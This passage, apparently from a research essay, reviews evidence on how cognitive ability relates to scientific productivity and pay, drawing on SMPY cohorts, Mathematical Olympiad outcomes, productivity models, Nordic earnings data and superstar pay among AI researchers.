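SMPY's fifth cohort lets researchers compare very high ability with a demonstrated commitment to science. Its members were graduate students who entered the study at about 24 because they were already on leading science, engineering and mathematics courses. Lubinski and colleagues surveyed 586 of them and 380 members of the top 1 in 10,000 group, who had entered because of one very high SAT score before they were 13. Both groups were in their mid-thirties when surveyed.

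Overall, the two groups did about equally well. The share with tenured or tenure-track jobs at the 50 highest-ranked universities did not differ significantly between them. In the 1 in 10,000 group, 43% had such a job, a medical degree or an income of at least $100,000, compared with 30% of the former graduate students. This measure favours doctors and executives, though, and is not much use for judging inventiveness.

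About 26.6% of the former graduate students held a patent, compared with 14.5% of the 1 in 10,000 group and 19.0% of those who had qualified for that group in mathematics. Much of the gap is due to choice of career, since 69% of the former graduate students were scientists, engineers or university teachers, compared with 46% of the 1 in 10,000 group. If everyone with a patent worked in one of these jobs, the patent rates within them would be 38% and 32%, so any extra ability in the 1 in 10,000 group would not have made them more likely to patent once they were in a suitable job.

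It is unknown how much more able the gifted group was than the graduate students. Many of the students scored close to the maximum on the quantitative part of the GRE, and some may have been just as able. Admissions committees had chosen them for their achievements and interest in the subject as well as their scores. The result is compatible with ability having a large effect on invention, but it counts against the idea that a very high score matters more for invention than years of demonstrated interest and success in science.

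The results for women show the effect of interests most clearly. Of the women in the 1 in 10,000 group, 4.3% held patents, or 9.1% of those who had qualified for the group in mathematics, compared with 20.9% of the women who had been top graduate students. Lubinski (2023) explains career choices with the theory of work adjustment, according to which people thrive in jobs that suit both their interests and their abilities. Very able people usually have several such jobs to choose from. Mathematically gifted women in SMPY were more likely than the men to have strong verbal ability and broad interests, and to go into medicine, law or other fields where patents are uncommon.

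### Which graduate students became leaders

McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, searched the internet for all 714 graduate students 25 years after they joined the study. They classed 152 as STEM leaders and counted the 24 people they could not find as non-leaders. Most of the leaders qualified through a tenured post at a research university, at least 75 publications or at least $2.75 million in grants. Eighteen had at least 20 patents. Some qualified as senior executives or officials, so the label covers general career success as well as inventive output.

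Those who became leaders had almost the same GRE scores as those who did not. On the quantitative section, the men who became leaders averaged 757 and the other men 746, while the women who became leaders averaged 733 and the other women 735. None of the differences was statistically significant. The 2021 review *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* lists cognitive aptitudes among the traits associated with leadership in this study, but McCabe and colleagues did not find that association. The test could hardly have detected a difference, though, because about 30% of the men in each group had the maximum score. The researchers call it inappropriate for comparing people at this level.

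The clearest difference was in working hours.

| Hours worked per week in their mid-thirties | Leaders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| Women | 51.9 | 46.0 |

Success could partly explain these figures, since a professor with a large laboratory has more to do. But some of the difference had already appeared in graduate school, when the women who later became leaders spent 58 hours a week on research and study and the other women spent 51. For men, those hours did not differ significantly between future leaders and the others, but the future leaders spent about four fewer hours a week on leisure.

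Leaders had also described themselves in their twenties as more self-confident and dominant, and the men who became leaders had shown a stronger interest in theory and scientific investigation. McCabe and colleagues compared dozens of traits, including 37 personality scales and 44 work preferences, without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The difference in hours is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't account for the leaders' success by itself. An extra seven hours is about 14% more work, and many of the leaders exceeded a typical scientist's number of publications by far more than 14%.

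## Mathematical Olympiad scores and later research

The GRE cannot distinguish between the strongest graduate students because so many of them reach its maximum score. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, is much harder. Contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. Each country sends up to six of its best students, yet the average score between 1981 and 2000 was only 16. In 2000 a gold medal required 30 points, so gold medallists' scores could still range from 30 to 42.

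All contestants in a given year attempt the same newly written problems, so their scores can be compared across countries. The organisers also publish every result, so Agarwal and Gaule could follow all the contestants, including those who never became mathematicians.

Agarwal and Gaule treat an olympiad score as a measure of a teenager's problem-solving capacity, which may come from innate ability, practice or both. The score is not an IQ, and because the test has only six problems, it depends partly on luck with the topics. Research also differs from the contest, because mathematicians have to choose their own questions, some of which turn out to have no answer within reach, while contestants have a few hours to solve problems they know have solutions.

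### The gain from each extra point

Agarwal and Gaule studied the 4,710 people who last competed in the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They looked them up in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of mathematics doctorates, and in MathSciNet, which lists mathematical publications and citations. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the profession, and who had won a Fields Medal. The published averages imply that seven or eight contestants won the medal.

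The estimates in the table are from Agarwal and Gaule's online appendix. They control for the contestant's country and for the year, since some years' problems are harder. The last column rescales them to a one-SD difference in contestants' scores, which is 11.3 points.

| Outcome | Average contestant | Gain per point | Gain per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics doctorate | 22% | 1.0 percentage point | 11 percentage points |
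| Doctorate from a top-ten programme | 7% | 0.5 points | 6 points |
| Publications | 3.3 | 2.6% | 1.3 times as many |
| Citations | 35 | 4.3% | 1.6 times as many |
| Congress speaker | 0.9% | 0.12 points | 1.4 points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 points | 0.3 points |

These are large differences within a group of exceptional people, and they are strong evidence against a plateau at an IQ of 120. But scores alone account for only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations (a correlation of about 0.28). That correlation is at the upper end of those Harmon found for fellowship candidates.

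An SD of contestants' scores is probably a much smaller step in ability than an SD of the population, but no reliable method converts olympiad points into IQ points. The data therefore show that output keeps rising at a very high level of ability, but not how fast it rises per IQ point. If the contestants were simply the top 1 in 10,000 on a normal curve, an SD among them would be only about 3.5 IQ points. A 1.3-fold increase in publications over so small a step would be a far steeper rise than in Finland, where 15 points multiplied the chance of inventing by about 1.7 near the top. But the contestants are not such a group, because a place on the Chinese team is much harder to win than a place on a small country's team, and two contestants with the same IQ may differ by years of practice.

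The third problem of each day is, by convention, the hardest. Compared with a point on another problem, a point on one of these is associated with about 1.5 times the gain in the chance of a doctorate and 1.8 times the gain in publications and citations. The difference for publications is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger gains show that the test still distinguishes between people at its upper end. They are weaker evidence that returns increase with ability, because a point on a problem few contestants can solve may represent a bigger step in ability than a point on an easy one.

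### Entering mathematics and succeeding in it

A constant percentage gain per point means the absolute gain grows with the score. For a contestant expected to receive 100 citations, scoring one SD higher would add 60, and a second SD would add another 96.

Agarwal and Gaule assumed that each extra point raises output by a constant percentage, because they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of output. Their figures for contestants near the medal cut-offs allow a rough check. The logarithm for publications averages 0.38 near the bronze cut-off and 0.94 near the gold one. If these cut-offs were usually about 19 points apart, as they were in 2000, the logarithm rises by 0.029 per point between them, compared with 0.026 over the whole range. The percentage gain therefore does not seem to shrink between bronze and gold.

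Many contestants never published any mathematics, and zero has no logarithm, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to every publication count before taking logs. On this scale, going from no publications to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 120. The estimate of 2.6% per point therefore mixes two effects: high scorers are more likely to become mathematicians, and high-scoring mathematicians publish more.

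A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain in research output comes from higher scorers being more likely to enter the field. If only people with mathematics doctorates publish mathematics, and the additional people who take doctorates at higher scores publish as much as the rest, the increase in doctorates accounts for about three-quarters of the gain in both publications and citations.

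The remaining quarter of contestants, those with mathematics doctorates, are more relevant to what ability adds among trained researchers. In a 2018 draft, Agarwal and Gaule repeated the analysis for these 1,023 people. Each additional point is associated with about 2% more publications and 4% more citations. A difference of 11.3 points therefore corresponds to about 1.25 times as many publications and 1.6 times as many citations. Adding one to each count distorts these figures much less, because most people with doctorates have published something. The link with publications and citations is somewhat weaker, but still positive, among people who competed in the same year and attended the same graduate school.

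The Olympiad evidence is better for trained researchers than the SMPY comparisons by degree, which group lawyers with engineers. It may understate the effect of ability, because universities also select on other traits. It covers only mathematicians.

### Fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal

Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad who had mathematics doctorates were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading programmes. They also had more publications and citations, but these differences were proportionally much smaller. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that talent may matter even more for exceptional research than for routine work.

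The fifty-fold ratio depends on a small number of Fields medallists. There were 145 gold medallists with doctorates and 9,049 graduates of the leading programmes, some of whom were also gold medallists. Seven Fields Medals in the first group and nine in the second would give a ratio of about 50, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 18 to 130. Gold medallists are clearly much more likely to win a Fields Medal, but the estimate of 50 is too imprecise to use in further calculations.

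The propensity model used for the Finnish data also gives higher ratios for rarer achievements. Suppose that the gold medallists' propensity to succeed in mathematics is normally distributed and averages one SD above that of the other graduates. An achievement that 10% of the others reach would be about four times as common among the gold medallists, and one that 0.1% of the others reach would be about 18 times as common. A ratio of 50 would require a gap of about 1.4 SDs, which is large for two groups of highly trained mathematicians. But the model can explain such a ratio without assuming that talent works differently for the greatest discoveries.

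Of the 26 Fields Medals awarded from 1994 to 2018, 14 went to former IMO medallists, 12 of whom had won gold. Some of the other 12 winners may never have entered the IMO. Agarwal and Gaule stress that a mathematician can succeed without doing well at olympiads or even liking them.

### Other prizes and other olympiads

The Fields Medal is limited to mathematicians no older than 40, so data on other prizes are also useful. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, report that 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists later win a major science prize, about 60 times the rate among alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Only about 1,000 people a year win science olympiad medals, but these medallists win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes.

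A 2024 draft by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang gave lower figures: 1 in 56 IMO gold medallists won a major prize, and olympiad medallists won 5% of the prizes. Changes in the list of prizes may explain the difference, and the exact rates depend on how one counts. The draft is still useful because it compares medals. About 1 in 150 silver medallists won a major prize. The table uses the draft's regression, which gives slightly lower rates for gold and silver. The table also assumes that contestants' ability is normally distributed, with the top twelfth winning gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze.

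| IMO medal | Average ability (SDs from the contestants' mean) | Prizewinners per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Silver | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Gold | 1.8 | 17.1 |

Each SD adds about 5 prizewinners per 1,000 between bronze and silver and about 13 between silver and gold, but the proportional gain stays about the same (each SD multiplies the rate by 3.9 and then by 3.4). A steady effect of ability on a rare outcome would produce this pattern, which also appears in Finland and in SMPY. The pattern is uncertain here because IMO contestants won fewer than 90 of the prizes in the draft's count, too few to measure precisely how the gain per SD changes.

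The results differ greatly by subject. IMO contestants won 82% of the prizes that went to former olympiad contestants, including 11 outside mathematics. Informatics contestants won 10 prizes, physics contestants 9, chemistry contestants one, and biology contestants none. Yet two-thirds of top scorers in chemistry earned doctorates, about the same share as in mathematics, so chemists leaving science does not explain the difference.

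Agarwal and colleagues doubt that equipment and luck, which may matter more in laboratory research, are the whole explanation, because IMO contestants also win prizes in other sciences. They suggest mathematics problems may be a better test of the abilities research requires. They also point out that mathematics contests need only pen and paper and attract more entrants, so their winners have beaten a larger field.

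The number of prizes in each field probably explains a little of the difference between subjects. *The “Missing Nobels”* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) found that, in a ranking of the 99 most prestigious science prizes, mathematics has many for its size and computer science has few. But the life sciences also have many, and biology medallists won none of them. The biology olympiad began only in 1990, so its contestants have had less time to win, but the chemistry olympiad dates from 1968. Whatever the reason, the evidence supports a strong link between contest results and the greatest scientific success only in mathematics and, to a lesser degree, computing.

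Prizes might also favour people who start early. The Fields Medal does, because it has an age limit, but only three of the 99 prizes are aimed at early-career researchers, so age limits cannot explain the wider result. A more serious concern is that the count of prizes ended when the oldest contestants in the 2024 draft were only about 60 and the youngest were under 40. It therefore leaves out scientists who do their best work late or wait decades for recognition.

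Gullich, Barth and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think that many people develop late. They find that exceptional young performers tend to have practised one discipline intensively and progressed fast, while world-class adults more often practised several disciplines and progressed gradually at first. If so, the best 18-year-olds and the best 40-year-olds are to a large extent different people. This is compatible with the olympiad results, since gold medallists can be many times more likely to win a major prize even though 97 in 100 of them never do and most prize winners have no olympiad medal.

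### Training, interest and doors that a medal opens

Contestants prepare for years, and preparation raises scores. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 620 gifted students from 44 countries. Some were offered a place on an 18-week online course in combinatorics, and the others were given equivalent materials to study alone. Being offered a place raised final exam marks by 0.16 SDs on average. Many students hardly took part, and the estimated gain for those who stayed fully engaged was 0.66 SDs. Thirty-nine of the students later competed at the IMO, where those who had been offered a place did better on the combinatorics problems but not on the rest.

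An olympiad score therefore partly reflects good coaching, which could bias the link between scores and later research in either direction. If coaching teaches only contest technique, it adds noise to the scores and makes ability look less important than it is. But a well-coached student may also have had better teachers and more help with university applications, which would make ability look more important than it is. Calaway finds that mathematics teachers who organise clubs and competitions cause exceptional students to win honours, enter selective universities and take up careers in science and technology. Controlling for country does not remove such differences between contestants from the same team.

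Interest in mathematics could also explain the link between scores and later research. Everyone at the IMO has spent a great deal of free time on the subject, so interest varies less among contestants than among ordinary pupils, but the keenest may still practise more, score higher and then stay in the field. Among medallists, those with higher scores are more likely to work in university mathematics, but hardly more likely to hold academic jobs in other subjects or visible jobs in industry. This could reflect either a specific talent for mathematics or a specific interest in it. Among people with doctorates, all of whom were interested enough to spend years on mathematical research, higher scorers still produced more, which is some evidence that interest does not explain the whole link.

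A third possibility is that the medal itself leads to later success, by impressing universities or giving a teenager confidence. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants just above a medal cut-off with contestants just below it. The organisers set the cut-offs after the contest, so nobody can aim for them. In 2000, students with 30 points got gold and students with 29 got silver, though the first group was on average hardly better. If the medal itself helps, careers should differ sharply at the cut-off.

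| Outcome | Effect of getting the better medal | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics doctorate | 1.4 percentage points | 2.5 |
| Doctorate from a top-ten programme | 1.5 percentage points | 1.4 |
| Publications | 1.2% | 7.2 |
| Citations | 1.1% | 10.4 |

None of these effects differs significantly from zero, and a better medal adds at most about six percentage points to the chance of a doctorate, compared with 11 points for a score one standard deviation higher. Medals therefore cannot explain most of the link between scores and later research. These estimates combine all three medal cut-offs. The estimate for gold alone is too imprecise to be of much use, with a standard error of 16 percentage points for doctorates. An IMO gold medal could still bring opportunities that silver does not, which would matter for the comparisons of prizewinners.

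Contestants who won the same medal can list the same award on an application. In the 2018 draft, Agarwal and Gaule found that within the gold group and within the bronze group, medallists with higher scores did better on all four outcomes. Among silver medallists, the link was significant for only two. Together with the cut-off results, this makes it likely that the scores reflect real differences between the contestants. It remains open how much of those differences is due to ability and how much to training.

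### Contestants from poorer countries

Contestants from low-income countries produce less mathematical research than contestants from high-income countries with the same scores. Agarwal and Gaule report 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations, but they took these percentages directly from differences in logarithms, which is accurate only for small differences. An exact conversion gives about 29% and 43%. The 95% confidence interval for publications is about 10% to 43% fewer, allowing for similarities between contestants from the same country.

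The disadvantage of coming from a poor country is as large as the effect of scoring about 12 points lower, slightly more than one SD. This is enough to cancel the advantage of scoring in roughly the top sixth instead of at the average.

Nearly all of the gap in research output arises because fewer contestants from low-income countries enter the profession. They are 15 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, about 26% of whom take one. Among people who have a doctorate, the gap in output is small and uncertain, and there is no clear gap among those who attended the same graduate school. The missing doctorates are ones that contestants would have taken in their home countries, and weak mathematics departments there seem to be part of the reason. In the International Monetary Fund's magazine, F&D (2025), Agarwal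 also mentions a lack of access to top universities, institutional support and global networks.

Poorer contestants are less likely to have competed more than once, which suggests that they trained less than richer contestants with the same score. If they had trained harder, the same score would indicate less ability. Medallists from low-income countries are also not significantly more likely to hold academic jobs in other subjects or visible jobs in industry, so there is little sign that they chose better-paid careers over mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule more often found no trace of them online.

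The gap in research output between rich and poor countries is wider among high scorers, so an extra point leads to less additional research in a poor country than in a rich one. Over the two decades, the difference in doctorates between rich and poor countries narrowed considerably for bronze and silver medallists, but not for gold medallists.

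## The unequal distribution of research output and pay

IMO contestants who score one SD above the average later receive about 1.6 times as many citations. Citation counts differ much more than that among working mathematicians, and publications and patents are just as unequal in most fields. Test scores form a bell curve without such extremes, partly because testers define IQ that way and partly because a raw score is a sum of many small successes, and such sums tend towards a bell shape. People with similar scores can differ enormously in output, but this doesn't show that small differences in ability have enormous effects.

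### Lotka's and Shockley's counts

The statistician Alfred Lotka found a simple rule for how unequal scientists' output is. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), he counted the contributions of physicists listed in a history of the subject, and of chemists in *Chemical Abstracts* whose surnames began with A or B. The number of authors with n contributions was roughly proportional to 1/nᵃ, where a was 2.02 for the physicists and 1.89 for the chemists.

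If the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², then for every 100 authors with one paper there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 61% of authors have a single paper and 6% have ten or more. If nobody has more than 300 papers, that 6% have written 55% of all the papers.

Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) criticise Lotka for leaving the most prolific authors out of his calculation and for fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, which statisticians now consider an unreliable way to identify a power law. Lotka's law is therefore a poor guide to the most prolific authors, and it also leaves out scientists who never publish.

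William Shockley, the physicist whom Terman's team had rejected when he was a boy, studied everyone on the professional staff of large laboratories, including those who published nothing. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) shows a typical result, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small group wrote a large part of the papers. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, Shockley found in 1957 that a laboratory's best researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive, who were also the most numerous.

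### Output as a product of skills

Shockley explained these gaps by arguing that a scientist needs several skills to publish a paper, and that output is proportional to their product:

output = s₁ × s₂ × … × s₈

His eight skills included thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and persisting when a journal asks for changes. Someone 25% better than a colleague at all eight will produce about six times as much (1.25⁸), because the skills multiply. If output were the average of the eight skills instead, the same person would produce only 25% more.

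The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so under this model the logarithm of output tends towards a bell curve. Output itself is then lognormal, with a long tail of very productive people, even if each skill follows a bell curve. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) likewise predicts heavy tails where skills multiply and thin tails where they add.

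80,000 Hours also describes a related model, O-ring production, in which a task succeeds only if every step does. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a project has ten steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 60%. Halving the errors again, to reach 97.5% per step, raises it only to 78%. But in a project of 100 steps, that second improvement raises the chance about 13-fold, from 0.6% to 8%. In this model, returns diminish on projects that able people usually complete anyway, but the same improvement can be very valuable on much harder ones.

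Neither model shows how much of the advantage comes from ability as reasoning tests measure it. Suppose that Shockley's eight skills are unrelated, that one SD in a skill makes a person 25% better at it, and that a test measures one of the eight perfectly. One SD on the test then raises output by 25%, and the test's correlation with the logarithm of output is 1/√8, or about 0.35. If ability instead improved all eight skills by 25% per SD, one SD would multiply output by about six. The real effect is probably between these two, since reasoning ability plausibly helps people choose problems and recognise results but has less to do with persistence. AI Impacts similarly suggests that Shockley's tenfold gaps may reflect learning, non-cognitive skills or several loosely related abilities.

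### The same tail with large or small returns

A simple model shows how little the tail of output reveals about returns to ability. Let y be the natural logarithm of a researcher's output, measured from the average, and let z be ability in SDs from the average. Then

y = rz + u

where u covers everything else that affects output, such as persistence, colleagues and luck. If y has an SD of 1, r is the correlation between ability and log output. The values here are illustrative, although an r of 0.3 is close to the correlation of about 0.28 among olympiad contestants.

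When the correlation r is 0.3, one SD of ability multiplies expected output by exp(0.3), or about 1.35, and three SDs multiply it by exp(0.9), or about 2.5. But the top 1% of producers are at least 2.33 SDs above the average in log output, so each produces at least exp(2.33) times as much as the median researcher, or about ten times as much. The table shows the results for other correlations.

| Correlation of ability with log output | Effect of one SD of ability on expected output | Effect of three SDs | Average ability of the top 1% of producers (SDs above the mean) |
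|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 times | 6 times | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 times | 15 times | 2.4 |

The distribution of output is the same in all four rows, so knowing only that the top 1% produce at least ten times as much as the median does not show whether a three-SD difference in ability multiplies output by 15 or has no effect. Distinguishing these cases requires data that match test scores to output, such as the olympiad data.

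The model also assumes that each SD of ability multiplies output by the same factor, and the tail isn't evidence for that either. With a correlation of 0.3, ability accounts for only 9% of the variation in log output, so the tail would look almost the same if ability had no effect above some level.

These SDs measure variation within the group studied. Three SDs among scientists may be fewer than 20 IQ points, so the 2.5-fold gain is not an upper limit on the effect of a much larger increase in ability.

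### Luck and accumulated advantage

A heavy tail can arise even among people of identical ability. If success brings grants, students and invitations, someone with ten papers might be twice as likely to write the next paper in a field as someone with five. Small early differences, which may be pure luck, then grow. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, worked out the mathematics of this process, called cumulative advantage, in 1976. He found that it includes an inverse-square law like Lotka's as a limiting case. Aguinis (2015) later applied the idea to productivity in 229 data sets with 633,876 observations, and found lighter tails in jobs that limit how much one person can produce.

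In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues reconstructed thousands of careers in seven disciplines to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work in chemistry late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

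Although the timing is random, scientists differ in their chances of writing a great paper. Sinatra and colleagues first tested a model in which every paper's citations are drawn at random from the same distribution, so that scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model failed, partly because scientists who wrote the most cited papers also tended to have highly cited papers in the rest of their work. In the model that replaced it, a paper's citations are Q × p, where Q is fixed for each scientist and p is drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone.

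Luck accounts for about 82% of the variation in log citations between papers, since the variance of log p (luck) is 0.93 and that of log Q (the scientist's own factor) is 0.21. A one-SD increase in luck multiplies a paper's citations by 2.6, and a one-SD increase in Q multiplies them by 1.6. A scientist at the 99th percentile of Q receives about 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist. This is a large advantage, but much smaller than the gaps between individual papers.

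Luck matters much less over a whole career, because good and bad luck average out across papers. The median scientist in the sample wrote about 28 papers. Over that many papers, this kind of luck accounts for only about 7% of the variation in log total citations, and differences in Q and the number of papers account for the rest. Scientists with a higher Q also tend to publish somewhat more.

Sinatra and colleagues estimate Q from citations, so it reflects anything that regularly attracts citations to a person's work and is not a measure of ability. Sinatra has described it as a measure of how the scientific community perceives someone's output, which may also reflect the scientist's institution, location and gender. The team found that Q stays constant throughout a career. This counts against the idea that every success makes later papers better cited, but it does not rule out lasting benefits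 from a lucky start, such as a first job at a famous university.

Later researchers have disagreed about what Q represents. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the model to creative careers outside science and produced results consistent with those for scientists. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) replaced the constant Q with one that is higher for part of a career. Cognitive ability changes too slowly in adults to explain why such a streak begins or ends.

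*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) goes further and disputes the need for a talent parameter. Studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to another suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. In a model based on this copying, papers that have already been cited collect more citations by chance. The simplest version did not fit the findings of Sinatra and colleagues, but an upgraded version could also account for them. So citation patterns alone can't establish how much of a successful career is due to talent.

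### Pay and test scores in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Pay is another possible measure of what ability is worth, and some Nordic registers link it to conscripts' test scores. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,387 Swedish men who had taken the army's compulsory test at 18 or 19. They averaged each man's wages over the 11 years centred on age 40 and calculated the average test score at each level of pay.

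Men's cognitive ability scores rose clearly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at about one SD above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Ability also levelled off among men in the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between, for example, doctors, lawyers, professors and judges are unrelated to their cognitive abilities.

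Keuschnigg and colleagues predicted a plateau because they expected family background and luck to matter most at the top. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* connects their argument to a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu. In that model, early success makes later success more likely, so a moderately skilled person with a lucky start can overtake a highly skilled one. Because moderately skilled people are much more common, they can make up most of the highest performers.

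The Swedish result describes the ability of people at each level of pay, so it is not evidence that extra ability stops raising pay above a certain point. Suppose a country has 100 very able men and 900 others, who are paid as follows.

| | Very able men (100) | Other men (900) | Very able share of the pay group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pay | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Very high pay | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Average ability is the same in both pay groups, so a graph like the Swedish one would show a plateau, even though a very able man is six times as likely as another man to reach either level of pay. Other Swedish research, which starts from ability and looks at later pay, shows no plateau. The review *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes a study by Lindqvist and colleagues in which earnings rose with ability in every group, most steeply among the lowest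 scorers and at similar rates in the other groups.

One objection to the Swedish study is that its test scores are coarse. They run from 1 to 9, and about 15% of the men scored 8 or 9, so the data cannot distinguish a fairly able man from an exceptional one. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) adds that the top 1% consists of only about 590 men. That is still enough men to estimate the group's average ability to within about 0.1 SDs, so the small sample could explain the slight dip at the top but not the plateau.

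The Finnish data suggest that coarse ability scores do not explain the flattening of the Swedish curve either. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and earnings at the same ages. His strictest sample had 336,000 men. Replacing the nine-point score with a much finer one made very little difference to the shape of the curve. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish graphs look almost the same. In the top tenth, the Finnish curve gets steeper instead of flattening.

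Finnish men at the 90th percentile of earnings score about 8 percentiles higher on average than men at the 80th, and men in the top 1% of earners score another 12 percentiles higher. The top 1% still average only the 80th percentile of ability. The register also replaces the highest wages with a single lower figure, which would if anything make the curve look flatter at the top than it is.

Terviö found nearly the same shape for a personality test that covers traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Scores on this test have a correlation of only 0.41 with scores on the reasoning test, so top earners are unusual in other ways too. Some of the extra pay that goes with high reasoning scores may therefore be a reward for these traits.

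Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then compared Finland with Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men from each country. The abstract of their paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that in both countries average ability rises fastest among the highest earners, and that very low scorers are almost absent from that group. Norway shows this rise even though its test also has only a nine-point score, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*. This is another reason to doubt that coarse scores caused the Swedish plateau.

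Terviö calls the difference between Sweden and Finland a mystery. Business owners may be able to take some of their income as capital gains, which would remove some of them from the top of the wage distribution, and the two countries may record such income differently. Future top earners in Sweden may also have made less effort on the test. Terviö doubts that the labour markets differ enough to explain the difference. Two countries show a steeper curve and one shows a flatter curve, so the plateau is not a general fact about top earners.

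Pay can also rise without a change in ability. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg used Swedish test scores and American data to study the surge in financial-sector wages. They found no evidence that the sector's workers had become more talented, either on average or at the top, and concluded that workers were capturing a growing share of the industry's profits.

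### Superstar pay among AI researchers

Pay in AI research is more unequal than in most professions. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that postdoctoral researchers in AI earn about $50,000 a year, while the best-paid researchers at leading companies earn over $30 million, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Epoch AI argues that small differences in quality could explain much of this gap, through what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect.

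Rosen's effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a large market and a larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute for it. Unlike truck drivers, actors can reach a large market with their work. According to Epoch AI, an American actor at the 90th percentile of pay earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

Suppose a company has revenue of $20 billion a year, and one researcher would raise it by 1.0% and another by 0.9%. The first is worth $200 million a year and the second $180 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $20 million more for the first, who is only about a tenth better. At a company with revenue of $20 million, the same difference would be worth $20,000. But if a company could get a gain of 1.8% by hiring two people like the second researcher, it would have little reason to pay a large premium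 for the first.

Epoch AI thinks AI companies meet both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users served by a few models, so a single improvement can reach all of them. Computing power is scarce, which makes it hard to replace one excellent researcher with several good ones. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time, from which a superstar would gain three insights and a very good researcher two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much if they all reach the same two insights.

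The superstar in this example gets 50% more from the experiments, which is a substantial advantage but far less than a hundredfold one. Competition can raise the pay premium further. A company that believes the winner of a race to automate much of human labour will earn trillions may pay very large sums for a slightly better chance of winning.

The pay gap also has causes unrelated to the superstar effect. Top researchers may know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and many manage teams. Pay also depends heavily on the employer. Epoch AI estimates ordinary salaries at leading companies at around a million dollars, so a postdoc who joined one could earn about 20 times as much without becoming any more able.

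This shows that small differences in quality could produce the observed pay, but not that the differences are small. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure the quality of researchers, and points out that if several research skills multiply together, as in Shockley's model, they would produce a heavy tail in pay as well. If researchers with a hundred times the pay were a hundred times better, an AI system that could simulate one of them would speed up research much more than one that simulated an average researcher. If much of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect, the advantage could be far smaller.

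### Inferring ability from output or pay

A long record of highly cited work is good evidence that a scientist has some lasting advantage over colleagues, since luck with individual papers mostly averages out over a career. It is much weaker evidence of exceptional reasoning ability. If ability and output correlate at 0.3, the top 1% of producers average only 0.8 standard deviations higher in ability than their colleagues, and many people of equal or greater ability produce far less.

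High pay supports a similar but less certain inference. Top earners in all three Nordic countries score well above average on reasoning tests, but pay also depends on the employer, the size of the market and bargaining power. Pay can also understate differences between researchers. Many universities pay professors on fixed scales, so a professor whose work is ten times as valuable as a colleague's may earn only slightly more.

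One cannot infer the size of a gap in ability from the size of the resulting gap in output or pay. Forecasters who estimate the ratio between top and median research taste from researchers' results therefore cannot attribute the whole ratio to cognitive ability. The share due to ability would matter less for an AI system that copied everything a top researcher can do, because the copy would also have that researcher's knowledge and persistence. It would not automatically have the researcher's reputation, well-placed colleagues or luck in choosing a first project.

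## Estimates that extend the human pattern to superhuman AI researchers

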